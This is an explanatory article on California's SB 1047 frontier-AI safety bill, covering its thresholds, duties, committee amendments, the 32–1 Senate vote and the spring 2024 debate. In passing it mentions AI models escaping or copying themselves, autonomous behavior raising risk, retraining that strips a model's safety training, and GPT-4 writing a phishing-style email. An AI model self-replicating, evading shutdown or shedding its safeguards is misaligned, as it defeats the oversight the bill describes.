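# The California Senate's 32–1 vote for the AI safety bill SB 1047, May 2024

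## What the bill required and how Senate committees changed it

On 21 May 2024 the California State Senate voted 32 to 1 for SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against mass-casualty weapons and other very large harms, both before training the models and before releasing them.

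Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Democratic Senators Richard Roth and Henry Stern signed on as coauthors, and Senator Susan Rubio, also a Democrat, joined them later in the spring. Three advocacy groups co-sponsored the bill, which in Sacramento means they worked for its passage from outside the Legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the first hearing, lists them as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

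A California bill starts in one chamber, whose Rules Committee sends it to one or more policy committees according to its subject. Each committee hears supporters and opponents and can pass the bill, pass it with amendments or hold it. The author can also amend the bill between hearings, and each round of amendments produces a new official print. A bill that would cost the state money then goes to the Appropriations Committee, which puts the more expensive bills on its suspense file and decides them all on one day. Bills that pass get a second reading, when the chamber adopts the committee's amendments, and then a third, when it debates and votes.

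A bill needs a majority of all seats to pass, which is 21 of 40 in the Senate, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The other chamber then repeats the process. If it changes the bill, the first chamber must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence, before the governor signs or vetoes it.

### Which models and which harms

The Senate voted on the text of 16 May. The next print of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), dated 5 June, still shows that wording beside the first Assembly changes. Under the Senate's wording, a model counted as a "covered model" if it was trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A model also counted if it was trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to match or beat, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than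 10^26 operations in 2024.

According to the Judiciary analysis, Wiener chose the threshold of 10^26 operations because more computing power predictably yields a more capable model on average. The largest models so far had probably taken only about 10^25 operations to train. Safety tests had found no hazardous capabilities in them but had found warning signs, so he thought it prudent to begin testing above 10^26. By his account, the bill covered no existing model. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same threshold for reports to the federal government. The bill's performance test addressed a different concern, that developers would learn to get the same capability from less computing power and a fixed threshold would become outdated.

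As a rule of thumb, a training run takes about six operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token (the word fragments it learns from). Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. With the same amount of text, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross it.

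The cost depends on the chip and the rent. Suppose that a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, that the developer gets 40 percent of the peak in practice, and that each chip rents for $2 an hour. Then 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and cost about $140 million. That fits the figure of over $100 million that Wiener's side gave. Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a law firm's notice from the day after the introduction, has it, and so does the campaign site's explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*

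The $100 million figure appeared in descriptions of the bill, but the text that the Senate passed set no minimum training cost. Wiener added one in June. The omission mattered because computing gets cheaper. At fifty cents an hour, the same run would cost about $35 million, and the Senate version would still have covered the model.

The bill's duties turned on whether a model had a "hazardous capability". That meant that someone could use it to cause one of a short list of harms, and that the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model:

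- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million in damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be crimes if a human did them;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out. A developer therefore could not rely on a model's safe behavior at release if a skilled team could train that behavior away.

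The bill classed copies of a model, modified versions of it and combinations of it with other software as "derivative models". The main duties stayed with the original model's developer, which had to plan for what others might make from it. The Senate text excluded only "entirely independently trained" models from the derivative class, so a company that retrained someone else's model, however heavily, did not take over those duties.

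### What developers had to do

Before training, a developer could decide whether its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", which lifted most of the requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a summary of the bill as it left the Senate, quotes the standard: the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications.

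One way a model could qualify for the exemption was if it would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a suitable reference model and had no greater general capability. The reference could be a model outside the bill that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or a covered model that was already exempt. Once one large model had passed its tests, developers of weaker models could rely on that result. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the computing threshold and the exemption as the bill's two ways of targeting dangerous models without burdening the rest.

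A developer that claimed the exemption had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. If it had made a mistake in good faith, it could stay in compliance by reporting the error within 30 days of the end of training and shutting the model off until the developer met the ordinary duties.

Those ordinary duties began before the first training run. The developer needed cybersecurity strong enough to keep sophisticated attackers from stealing the model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in a person's custody, control or possession. And it had to follow guidance from the Frontier Model Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, along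 with industry best practices.

The bill's central requirement was a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that, if it did, its safeguards would be enough to prevent the listed harms. It had to specify tests and the results a model needed to pass, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, and state the conditions for a full shutdown. Senior staff were accountable for carrying it out. The developer had to send a copy to the Frontier Model Division, review the protocol every year and report any change within ten business days. The developer could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of a listed harm remained despite these measures.

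The 16 April version of the bill sets out what developers had to do after training a model. The official digest of the June version still describes certification, incident reports and civil penalties in much the same terms, so the last Senate amendments kept that basic structure.

After training, the developer had to test the model to see whether it now qualified for the exemption. If it did not, the developer could still release it, but only with reasonable safeguards to prevent people from using the model, or a derivative of it, to cause one of the listed harms. The developer also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace the model's actions to the model and to the user responsible. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model for commercial, public or widespread use. The developer therefore judged its own model without a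 licensing step, and the state could challenge that judgment afterwards.

Each year, a developer without an exemption had to certify its compliance under penalty of perjury, in a document signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certification had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and test results, and assess the risk that the protocol would prove insufficient. The developer also had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or of facts that gave reason to believe one had occurred. Safety incidents included the theft or escape of a non-exempt model's weights, the critical failure of its safety controls, unauthorized use of a hazardous capability, and autonomous behavior that materially raised the risk of such use.

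Under the bill, a developer could not stop employees from reporting suspected violations to the attorney general or retaliate against them for doing so. These protections also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on hazardous capabilities. The developer also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who used it, and share the disclosures at least quarterly with officers and directors who had no conflict of interest.

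### Computing clusters, penalties and new state bodies

The bill applied to companies that rent out computing power as well as to developers. It defined a computing cluster by its network speed and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment, internet addresses and business purpose, and assess whether the customer meant to deploy such a model. The operator had to check this information every year, keep its records for seven years and be able to shut the cluster down in an emergency. Operators, and developers who sold access to covered models, also had to publish uniform price schedules.

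Only the attorney general could bring civil cases under the bill. A court could order a developer to stop, or even to delete the model and its weights, but only in cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Courts could also award damages, including punitive damages, to people who had been harmed. The bill capped civil penalties at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A company could not escape liability through a subsidiary set up for that purpose.

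The Frontier Model Division was to be part of the state's Department of Technology. It would review the annual certifications and publish summaries, advise the attorney general on possible violations, issue safety guidance, and release incident reports with the names removed. The bill also gave the division an advisory committee on open-source AI and let it charge fees to cover its costs. The division could not approve or refuse models, but developers would have to follow its guidance.

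The bill's other institution was CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. The Department of Technology would hire consultants to plan and create it, mainly for research into the safe deployment of large models but also to widen access to computing. In the bill as introduced, this part would take effect only if the Legislature funded it in a budget.

### Four committee votes and five amended prints

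Most of this design was already in the bill introduced in February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which had the 10^26 threshold, the same list of harms, the shutdown requirement and the same penalties. Its definition of a covered model was looser. "Similar performance" on benchmarks, as determined by industry practice and standard-setting bodies, was enough, and another clause covered any model that fell short on a particular benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability". The finding that released a developer from most duties was then called a "positive safety determination", and every developer of a covered model had to decide before training whether it could make one.

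Wiener's own amendments of 20 March changed "Systems" to "Models" in the act's name and rewrote the performance test. A model now met the test if it was trained with enough computing power to be expected to match a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, which fixed the year of comparison. The amendments removed the clause on otherwise similar capability and added the protection for good-faith errors. They also let cluster operators give free or discounted access to public bodies and academic researchers.

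The Judiciary Committee heard that version on 2 April and passed it 9–0, with two members not voting. In their analysis, committee staff had written that the central definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asked who would decide which benchmarks were the common ones. Wiener promised to work on the definition, but the question was still unresolved when the committee voted.

The committee's amendments appeared in the 8 April version of the bill. They added a definition of artificial intelligence, which the committee had assembled from federal and international sources, and corrected a drafting error. The words "in 2024" had been left in the main 10^26 threshold as well as in the performance test. Read literally, they would have limited the main threshold to models trained in that year.

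The 16 April print, again with Wiener's own amendments, changed the bill more. It renamed the positive safety determination the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, saying that a developer "may", rather than "shall", determine whether its model was safe enough. A company that preferred to follow the full set of duties no longer had to make this determination before training. The print also dropped standards recognized by academic or nonprofit experts, and those of standard-setting organizations, from the outside guidance that developers had to follow. The attorney general, whom the February text had required to sue on reasonable cause, could now choose whether to do so. The print removed a general rule that made all defendants in a case jointly liable for penalties but kept the rule against evasive corporate structures.

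Some of the spring's changes made the bill stricter for developers. Between February and mid-April, amendments added the anonymous channel for employees, the penalty of perjury for false annual certifications, and a broad duty to take any other measures reasonably necessary to prevent or manage hazardous capabilities. The exemption also became harder to qualify for. Lower benchmark scores were enough in February, but the April version also required that the model have no greater general capability than the reference model.

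On 23 April the Governmental Organization Committee passed the bill 11–0, with five members not voting. Wiener amended it again on 30 April, and the Appropriations Committee made the last Senate amendments on 16 May. Neither round affected the computing threshold, the performance test or the standard for the exemption, so the definition that Judiciary's staff had called unclear reached the floor unchanged since mid-April.

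On 6 May, the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 7–0 to place the bill on the suspense file, a procedural step that did not commit members to supporting it, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). On 16 May, the committee passed the bill 5–0 with amendments. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that all five Democrats voted yes and records no vote from either Republican, Brian Jones or Kelly Seyarto.

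The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024) lists 341 bills from that day. The committee held many of them back, including another AI bill, SB 970, and two of Wiener's own. It passed dozens by 5–2, so members who opposed a bill were willing to vote against it. Three other AI bills passed 7–0: one on standards for the state's AI contracts, one to create a research hub and one on AI accountability. SB 1047 passed 5–0, as did a bill on AI transparency. The two Republicans had supported milder AI measures but voted neither for nor against SB 1047. The bill had its second reading on 20 May and came up for a vote of the full Senate the next day.

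## The Senate vote of 21 May 2024

The Senate reached SB 1047 on a Tuesday evening, partway through a long list of bills. The bill took only a few minutes, according to a transcript published by CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization. Senators had finished 75 bills by dinner, and Steve Glazer, the Democrat presiding, wanted to reach 110 that night. He gave them 45 minutes to eat and called them back for 6:30.

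At third reading, a clerk reads out the bill's number, author and subject. The author speaks briefly and asks for an aye vote, and the presiding officer asks whether anyone else wants to speak. The clerk then calls the roll and repeats the names of those who did not answer, whom the Senate calls "absent members" even if they are at their desks. If a bill is short of votes, the presiding officer can leave the roll open, or "on call", and come back to it later. Just before dinner the Senate went back to two such bills, and one of them passed 22–12, one vote more than the minimum.

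SB 1047 was item 139 on the day's agenda and the fourth bill taken up after dinner. Wiener's speech was about 360 words long, which takes two or three minutes to say. Glazer asked whether any other senator wanted to speak, and nobody did. The clerk called the roll, then called the absent members once, and Glazer announced 32 ayes and one no.

### Wiener's case for the bill

Wiener told his colleagues that the bill was meant to promote the responsible development of very powerful AI models and to encourage competition and innovation in the industry. He praised AI's potential, then said that scientists, engineers and business leaders had repeatedly warned policymakers of severe consequences if nobody took precautions. He also said that two of the most cited researchers in machine learning supported the bill, but he did not name them or describe the harms they had in mind.

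Wiener argued that California had "an indispensable role to play" because the federal government might not act. He said that Congress was "not moving forward" and that the future of President Biden's executive order on AI was in doubt. A new president can revoke a predecessor's order without Congress's approval, and the next presidential election was less than six months away.

He then said that models above the bill's threshold would currently cost more than $100 million to train and would be substantially more powerful than any that existed. The word "currently" mattered because the text before the Senate set no minimum cost. Still, a senator listening to the speech would have correctly understood that the bill applied to no product then on the market and to very few companies.

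Wiener said those companies would have to take "basic precautions" and gave two examples, safety testing before release and cybersecurity. He did not mention the sworn certifications, the shutdown requirement, the penalties, the rules for computing clusters, the duty to plan for what other people might do with a modified copy of a model, or the Frontier Model Division. Vote Smart, which tracks politicians' votes, treated that office as the bill's main feature, listing the measure as one that "Establishes the Frontier Model Division to Regulate AI Models". A senator presenting a bill in two or three minutes will naturally pick its most agreeable parts, but a colleague who knew SB 1047 only from the speech would not have known that it created a new regulator.

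CalCompute, a public computing cluster, got more time than any single safety duty. Wiener presented it as a way for California to stay the world leader in AI, which gave senators who cared more about the industry than about catastrophic risk a reason to vote yes.

Toward the end of his remarks, Wiener said that people in the open-source and startup communities had given him feedback. He promised to keep collecting and using it once the bill reached the Assembly, so that the bill affected "only the truly largest and most powerful models". This was the closest he came to mentioning opposition. The promise also lowered the stakes of the vote, since a senator who thought the definitions too loose could support the bill that evening and expect a narrower one to come back. The Senate would have to vote again on any Assembly changes. Wiener finished by listing a number of AI startups, the Los Angeles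 Chamber of Commerce and AI safety organizations as supporters.

### The seven senators who did not vote

Of the Senate's 40 members, 33 voted. LegiScan lists the other seven as absent, but it also lists members who are present but don't vote that way, so the reason they didn't vote is unclear from that listing. Their votes would not have changed the outcome, since the bill needed 21 ayes and received 32.

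The California Legislature's history of the bill places the vote on page 4091 of the Senate Journal. LegiScan's list of votes gives totals without names, and the CalMatters transcript has only "Roll Call" where the clerk read the names. These records do not identify the senator who voted no. That senator gave no reason on the floor.

An earlier roll call that evening helps explain the missing votes. The transcript does name the senators voting on SB 984, a bill about labor agreements for public construction projects and the first taken up after dinner. Only Ben Allen, a Democrat, and Wiener, who presented SB 1047 three bills later, didn't answer in any of the three rounds of calling. The transcript is imperfect, since its individual votes add up to 29–9 and Glazer announced 28–10, but both totals have 38 senators voting.

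Most of the seven senators who did not vote on SB 1047 had been on the floor minutes earlier. At least six had voted on SB 984 shortly before, assuming that Wiener voted for his own bill, SB 1047. Immediately before SB 1047, at least five had voted on a housing bill that also drew 38 votes.

Some of the senators who did not vote on SB 1047 may have stepped out. Between those two bills, the Senate passed one on health data by 34–0, so at least four senators who had just voted on SB 984 did not vote on that one, and the total then went back up to 38. Senators come and go during a long session, and the clerk does not wait for them once a bill clearly has the votes. But a senator who dislikes a bill and expects it to pass anyway can also stay silent to avoid a recorded position, and the tally does not distinguish these senators from absent ones.

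Among the senators who did not vote, Allen is the most likely to have been absent. He missed every call on SB 984, and no vote that Vote Smart lists for that day had more than 39 senators taking part, as one would expect if one member was away all day. If he was still away when SB 1047 came up, his missing vote was not a judgment on the bill.

### Whether the vote was bipartisan

Economic Security California Action (2024), one of SB 1047's three co-sponsors, announced that night that the bill had passed with "broad bipartisan support". The vote was 32–1, with seven senators not voting. The Senate then had 32 Democrats and eight Republicans, so the totals are consistent with a party-line vote in which every Democrat voted for the bill, one Republican voted against it and seven Republicans did not vote.

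If Allen was absent, that exact split was impossible. Only 31 Democrats could have voted yes, so at least one of the 32 ayes must have come from a Republican. The vote would then be bipartisan in the minimal sense that at least one member of each party voted for the bill.

The vote totals do not establish broad Republican support, since they allow for anywhere from one to eight Republican ayes. The committee votes suggest a number toward the lower end. Neither Republican on the Appropriations Committee voted on the bill on 16 May, and all three Republicans on the first Assembly committee to hear it also withheld their votes in June, according to Open States. Given that pattern, it would be surprising if none of the seven senators who did not vote on the floor were Republicans.

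All eight Republicans had voted on SB 984, so they were present that evening. At least six voted against it, which shows they were willing to oppose a Democratic bill. At most one voted against SB 1047. Republican senators may not have been enthusiastic about SB 1047, but in May they had not organized against it.

The bill did not need Republican votes. Even if all eight Republicans had voted yes, the other 24 ayes would have come from Democrats, enough to pass it. Senator Scott Wiener's side also used the word "bipartisan" freely. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, an August press release from his office, applied it to the Senate's final vote, when nine senators voted no. The chamber had nine Republicans by then, because Marie Alvarado-Gil had left the Democrats earlier that month.

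### How the Senate treated other bills that day

Senators commonly pass bills without debate. SB 1047 was the seventh bill in a row that only its author spoke on, in a run that began before dinner. The figures below come from the CalMatters transcript, and the last column is calculated using the Senate's 40 seats.

| Bill | Subject | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 942 | Labels for AI-generated content | 32 | 1 | 7 |
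| SB 971 | In-state tuition for refugees at some community colleges | 33 | 4 | 3 |
| SB 977 | Redistricting in San Luis Obispo County | 31 | 8 | 1 |
| SB 984 | Labor agreements on public construction | 28 | 10 | 2 |
| SB 1016 | Health data on Latino and Indigenous groups | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| SB 1032 | Forgiveness of state housing loans | 31 | 7 | 2 |
| SB 1047 | Safety rules for the largest AI models | 32 | 1 | 7 |

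Ten senators voted against SB 984 without explaining why, so silence on the floor did not mean agreement or prevent a no vote. The single no vote on SB 1047 is therefore more informative than the lack of debate, because any senator who had decided the bill was bad could have voted no when the clerk called the roll.

The closest comparison to SB 1047 is SB 942, by Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat. It required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content and a tool for checking whether AI had made something. Becker told the Senate about the faked voice messages of President Biden and about a family in his district who had wired bail money after a call from someone they thought was their son. Nobody responded, and the bill passed 32–1 with seven senators not voting, the same result SB 1047 received after dinner. Both bills had also left the Appropriations Committee on 5–0 votes.

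Becker's bill dealt with fraud and disinformation that senators could already see, mainly by requiring a label, while Wiener's concerned disasters that no AI model had yet caused and could stop a company from training or releasing its product. The identical totals suggest that many senators did not weigh each bill closely on its own merits, but treated both as reasonable AI measures from Democratic colleagues that had come through committee without a no vote. However, the 32 senators who supported one bill may not have been the same 32 who supported the other, and a senator who read both bills carefully could have had good reasons to vote for both.

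Lopsided votes were also fairly common that week. Vote Smart lists two other bills that passed with a single no vote on 22 May, one on stolen goods in online marketplaces (33–1) and one on public universities (30–1).

SB 1446, which required stores to have one employee for every two self-checkout stations, passed on a closer vote of 25–12. Like SB 1047, it was a Democratic attempt to regulate technology, so the subject alone did not guarantee an easy vote. Every senator represents stores, shoppers and cashiers, and the cost of an extra employee is easy to picture. SB 1047 applied to a few developers and to models that did not exist yet. Its possible effects on startups and on people who build on open models were indirect and harder to estimate in May.

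Wiener's colleagues did not simply defer to him. His other bill that day, SB 961, required vehicles made from 2030 to warn drivers who exceed the speed limit. It passed 22–13, with five senators not voting, according to LegiScan, and would have failed if two of its supporters had not voted. Its margin was nine votes, compared with 31 for SB 1047. More senators were willing to vote against speed warnings than against rules for AI developers, which may mean the warnings worried them more.

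When senators did argue, it was often about familiar issues. Shortly before SB 942 came up, Republican Senator Shannon Grove attacked a bill by Democratic Senator Nancy Skinner on industrial emissions, saying that the state's climate planning relied on incomplete data. Skinner apologized for a remark about moving away from fossil fuels, which she said had started the argument and was not what her bill addressed. The bill passed 31–5. On the plastic bag bill that followed SB 1047, a coauthor responded to a change that bag manufacturers wanted. Senators already had settled sides on oil and plastic, but in May 2024 they did not on AI safety.

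Senators could also examine a bill outside the floor session. Staff had written analyses of SB 1047 for all three committees, and the California Legislature's list of documents includes another for the full Senate, dated 20 May, the day before the vote. At least 16 senators sat on a committee that had handled the bill, since the Governmental Organization Committee alone had 16 members. Others may have read the analyses, met lobbyists or questioned Wiener in private, which a transcript of the floor session would not show. The comparison with SB 942 makes it likely that many senators gave SB 1047 no special attention, but it cannot establish how much any one of them knew.

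## Who supported and opposed the bill in spring 2024

No senator spoke against SB 1047 on the floor, but people outside the Legislature had been arguing about it for weeks. Trade associations had registered their opposition by the first hearing in April. Programmers, investors and policy writers began discussing the bill on social media at the end of that month. Startups and investment firms mostly organized against it in June, after the Senate voted.

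### Positions registered by April

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its 2 April hearing lists 41 supporters, including the three co-sponsors, and nine opponents. Most supporters were AI safety groups, such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, or small technology and investment firms. The staff summary also mentions "labor organizations", but the list has only one, a council of iron workers' unions.

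All nine opponents were business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. None of the companies then training the largest models was listed under its own name as a supporter or opponent. Before the vote, the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that OpenAI and the other big developers had taken no position, as far as he could tell.

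The co-sponsors had different reasons for wanting the bill. The Center for AI Safety stressed the risk of catastrophe. It cited a warning from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that it was no longer obvious that new models couldn't copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. Economic Security California Action was worried about market power. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and that uniform prices would protect startups.

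The Chamber of Progress praised CalCompute but argued that the bill would entrench the biggest developers by giving special treatment to models built on existing ones, which would discourage companies from training new ones. By contrast, a coalition of industry associations objected that the bill also covered any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) by customers. The Chamber of Progress's reading was closer to the text, which left the main duties with the original developer.

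### Statements before and after the vote

The online argument grew quickly in late April, after a rumor that the Legislature was rushing the bill through. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, collected the objections and answered them one by one in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024). He thought the rumor was wrong and the bill was a good-faith effort with some clauses that needed repair. The critics he answered included Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research lab Answer.AI and had sent Wiener's team a personal submission on 29 April, and Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

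Mowshowitz also quoted endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so both had backed the bill before the Senate voted. Hinton called its approach "very sensible" and wanted a law "with real teeth". Bengio called it a practical way to test powerful systems and a major step toward the rules he had recommended. Senator Scott Wiener referred to both researchers on the floor without naming them. In a later statement, which Wiener's office was still using after the veto, Hinton said that nobody, including himself, would have predicted forty years earlier how far AI would progress. Both endorsed the bill's general approach, while many of its critics objected to particular clauses.

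On 20 May, the day before the vote, Wiener replied to the critics in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that he was considering changes to the definitions of covered and derivative models, and more than three months remained for amendments. The Senate therefore voted on two central definitions that Wiener had already said he might rewrite. He also wrote that the bill did not ban the training or deployment of any model. This oversimplified the bill, because the text barred a developer from training or releasing a model while an unreasonable risk of a listed harm remained.

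Wiener's press release on the vote called the bill a work in progress and included Hinton's endorsement. In a celebratory statement that night, Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, said that public demand had prevailed "amid heavy pushback from the tech industry".

Soon afterwards, Wiener held a town hall for the AI community. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report on the event, he rejected the accusation that big technology companies had written the bill and pointed out that TechNet opposed it. The AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, also opposed it by then. Wiener announced that the bill would soon cover only models that cost at least $100 million to train.

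Opposition kept growing after the concession. On 5 June Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and educator, urged his newsletter's readers to speak out against the bill. Two days later Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Combat California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reported that Silicon Valley entrepreneurs were stepping up their efforts to stop it. That month Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, asked whether the bill would end California's technology industry, according to The Nation (2024).

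The startup incubator Y Combinator published a letter of concern in June, according to GZERO Media. More than 140 startups signed it, by the count of From the New World, a newsletter that campaigned against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz followed in late June with a letter saying the bill would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment, Fortune (2024) reported. Policy groups and individuals also asked Wiener that month to change the bill substantially or withdraw it, in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024).

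### Open models and what others do with them

Many critics said the bill would ban open models, which anyone can download, run and modify because the developer publishes the weights. Some pointed to the shutdown requirement, since a developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. As late as June, ETCentric's *Tech Firms Push Back Against California AI Safety Regulation* said the bill would force companies to install "kill switches".

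That objection was based on a misreading of the text, which covered only copies in a person's "custody, control, or possession". Alexander found the words "a person" slightly ambiguous, but Wiener's office had told the magazine Asterisk that they intended the narrower reading. Mowshowitz thought the clause was too generous to open models, because a shutdown that leaves public copies running is of little use in an emergency.

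Critics had a stronger argument when they said that developers cannot control later modifications. The original developer would have stayed responsible even if a second company spent more on retraining the model than the original developer had spent on building it. Mowshowitz agreed that this needed fixing and suggested that responsibility pass to the second company once its retraining used 25 percent of the original computing power or 10^26 operations, whichever was less. After the vote, Wiener announced a 25 percent limit.

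Howard (2024) did not think that solved the problem. *What policy makers need to know about AI*, dated 17 June, gives the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese open model that told users Taiwan had never been a country. Someone retrained it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, less than one eight-hundredth of the 25 percent limit, and the new version called Taiwan a sovereign state with a disputed status.

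For a model trained with 10^26 operations, retraining at the limit would cost about $35 million at the $2-an-hour rate used earlier. But removing a model's safety training can take a few hours on one modest computer, according to Howard. The original developer would stay responsible for that change, even though it cannot prevent it once the weights are public. Howard concluded that requiring developers to show that a model is safe before release would rule out open release of any model above the threshold.

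Supporters accepted part of this reasoning. Alexander expected that developers could test and publish open models until a model could help build a nuclear weapon or bring down a power grid. They would then have to stop publishing such models unless someone found a way to keep safeguards in place, a requirement he agreed with. Wiener wrote in his letter of 20 May that even the next generation of models probably would not have such capabilities. The bill therefore did not ban open models in 2024, but it could eventually have kept the most capable ones closed. Alexander considered this a reason to support the bill, although Howard thought it was a serious drawback.

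### Whether the performance test would reach cheap models

The bill's performance test covered models expected to perform as well as a 2024 model that exceeded the computing threshold. In February, policy analyst Dean Ball had criticized an earlier version of this test in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in Hyperdimensional. He pointed out that small open models kept matching the performance of much larger ones from a year or two before, so a rule based on performance would reach startups as well as large companies.

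The May wording was open to this objection. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance to a tenth, a run of 10^25 operations, costing about $14 million at the same rate, could have produced a covered model. Mowshowitz conceded that by 2027 the test might apply to many more companies, but he defended it, arguing that a model's danger depends on what it can do, whatever it cost to train. He also pointed to the exemption for weaker models, but that would help startups only if developers of more capable models could still qualify for it.

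Wiener's $100 million minimum removed most of this problem but drew the opposite complaint. The June coalition letter, also published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, objected that the rules could cover one company permanently but not a competitor that trained an equal model for less money six months later. The letter also warned that the cost of a training run can be hard to determine and that the Frontier Model Division would have a reason to inspect companies' finances.

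### Certifying that a model is safe

Critics also said that no developer can promise that a general-purpose tool will never cause a disaster. In April, Ball (2024) asked in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had needed to guarantee that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. In an experiment described in his February essay, he asked GPT-4, in broken English, to write an email telling employees of a wastewater plant to reset their passwords, and it did. A hacker could use the email to steal those passwords, but nothing in the request indicated that purpose.

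The bill required a developer's safety protocol to give "reasonable assurance", an auditing term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. Mowshowitz thought he could already give that assurance for GPT-4 and its competitors, even if testers assumed that users would get around every safeguard. The exemption, which had a stricter standard, had been optional since 16 April. In June, the coalition letter still treated that standard as something every developer had to meet before training.

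Some critics also misread the list of harms. The bill counted cyberattack damage toward its $500 million threshold only if it came from attacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones. Ordinary fraud did not qualify under that clause. Quintin Pope, in comments that Mowshowitz quotes, started from the $12.5 billion in cybercrime losses that the FBI reported for 2023. He reasoned that if 5 percent of criminals used the best open model, the damage would be $625 million, which is over the threshold.

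Two related objections were consistent with the bill's text. The bill compared each model with having no covered model at all. Once such models became everyday office tools, one might arguably meet the test for a hazardous capability because a terrorist group used it for payroll. Mowshowitz wanted the bill to compare each model with covered models already known to be safe. Alexander objected to the rule against starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk, because a developer learns much of what a model can do only by training and testing it.

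The objection about perjury was mostly wrong. Ball wrote in February that a developer who was mistaken about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. Y Combinator wrote in June that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener (2024) pointed out on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. An honest mistake would therefore not count. Alexander, a psychiatrist, said he signed medical leave forms under penalty of perjury without fearing prison over a wrong diagnosis.

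The threat of a perjury charge could still have made cautious executives reluctant to sign, even if prosecutors would rarely have brought one. In September, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed perjury among the points opponents had distorted, along with the required level of confidence, the shutdown rule and the range of developers covered.

### Regulating uses instead of models

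In April, Howard asked for rules on risky uses of AI, such as those in healthcare and criminal justice, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). In June, Ng made the same case in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) by comparing an AI model to an electric motor, which can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that motor makers would stop making useful motors if the law held them responsible for bombs. Ng overstated the bill's effect, since it required reasonable safeguards and did not make a developer liable for every harmful use, but he was right that it put duties on the maker of a general tool.

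Ari Kagan, who represented one of the co-sponsors at the town hall, replied that the harms on the bill's list were already crimes. He argued that another law against them would not deter a terrorist group willing to kill thousands of people, so somebody had to act before the group got the tool.

Howard came close to conceding this on 19 June in a follow-up, *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* (Howard, 2024). He wrote that rules for finished products would stop well-meaning companies from causing harm by accident but would not stop someone who meant to cause it. He called the choice between tighter control and wider access a question of values. Ng and Howard put more weight on what people lose when a few companies control the best models, while Kagan put more weight on what one malicious user could do.

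Howard also argued that the bill accidentally covered almost nothing. It defined an AI model as a system whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, and he thought a newly trained language model, which only predicts words, did not qualify. He found that the definition came from work on another bill, AB 2885, and that the earlier definitions it drew on all described complete systems. The drafting was awkward, but a court would have been reluctant to interpret the bill in a way that made it pointless.

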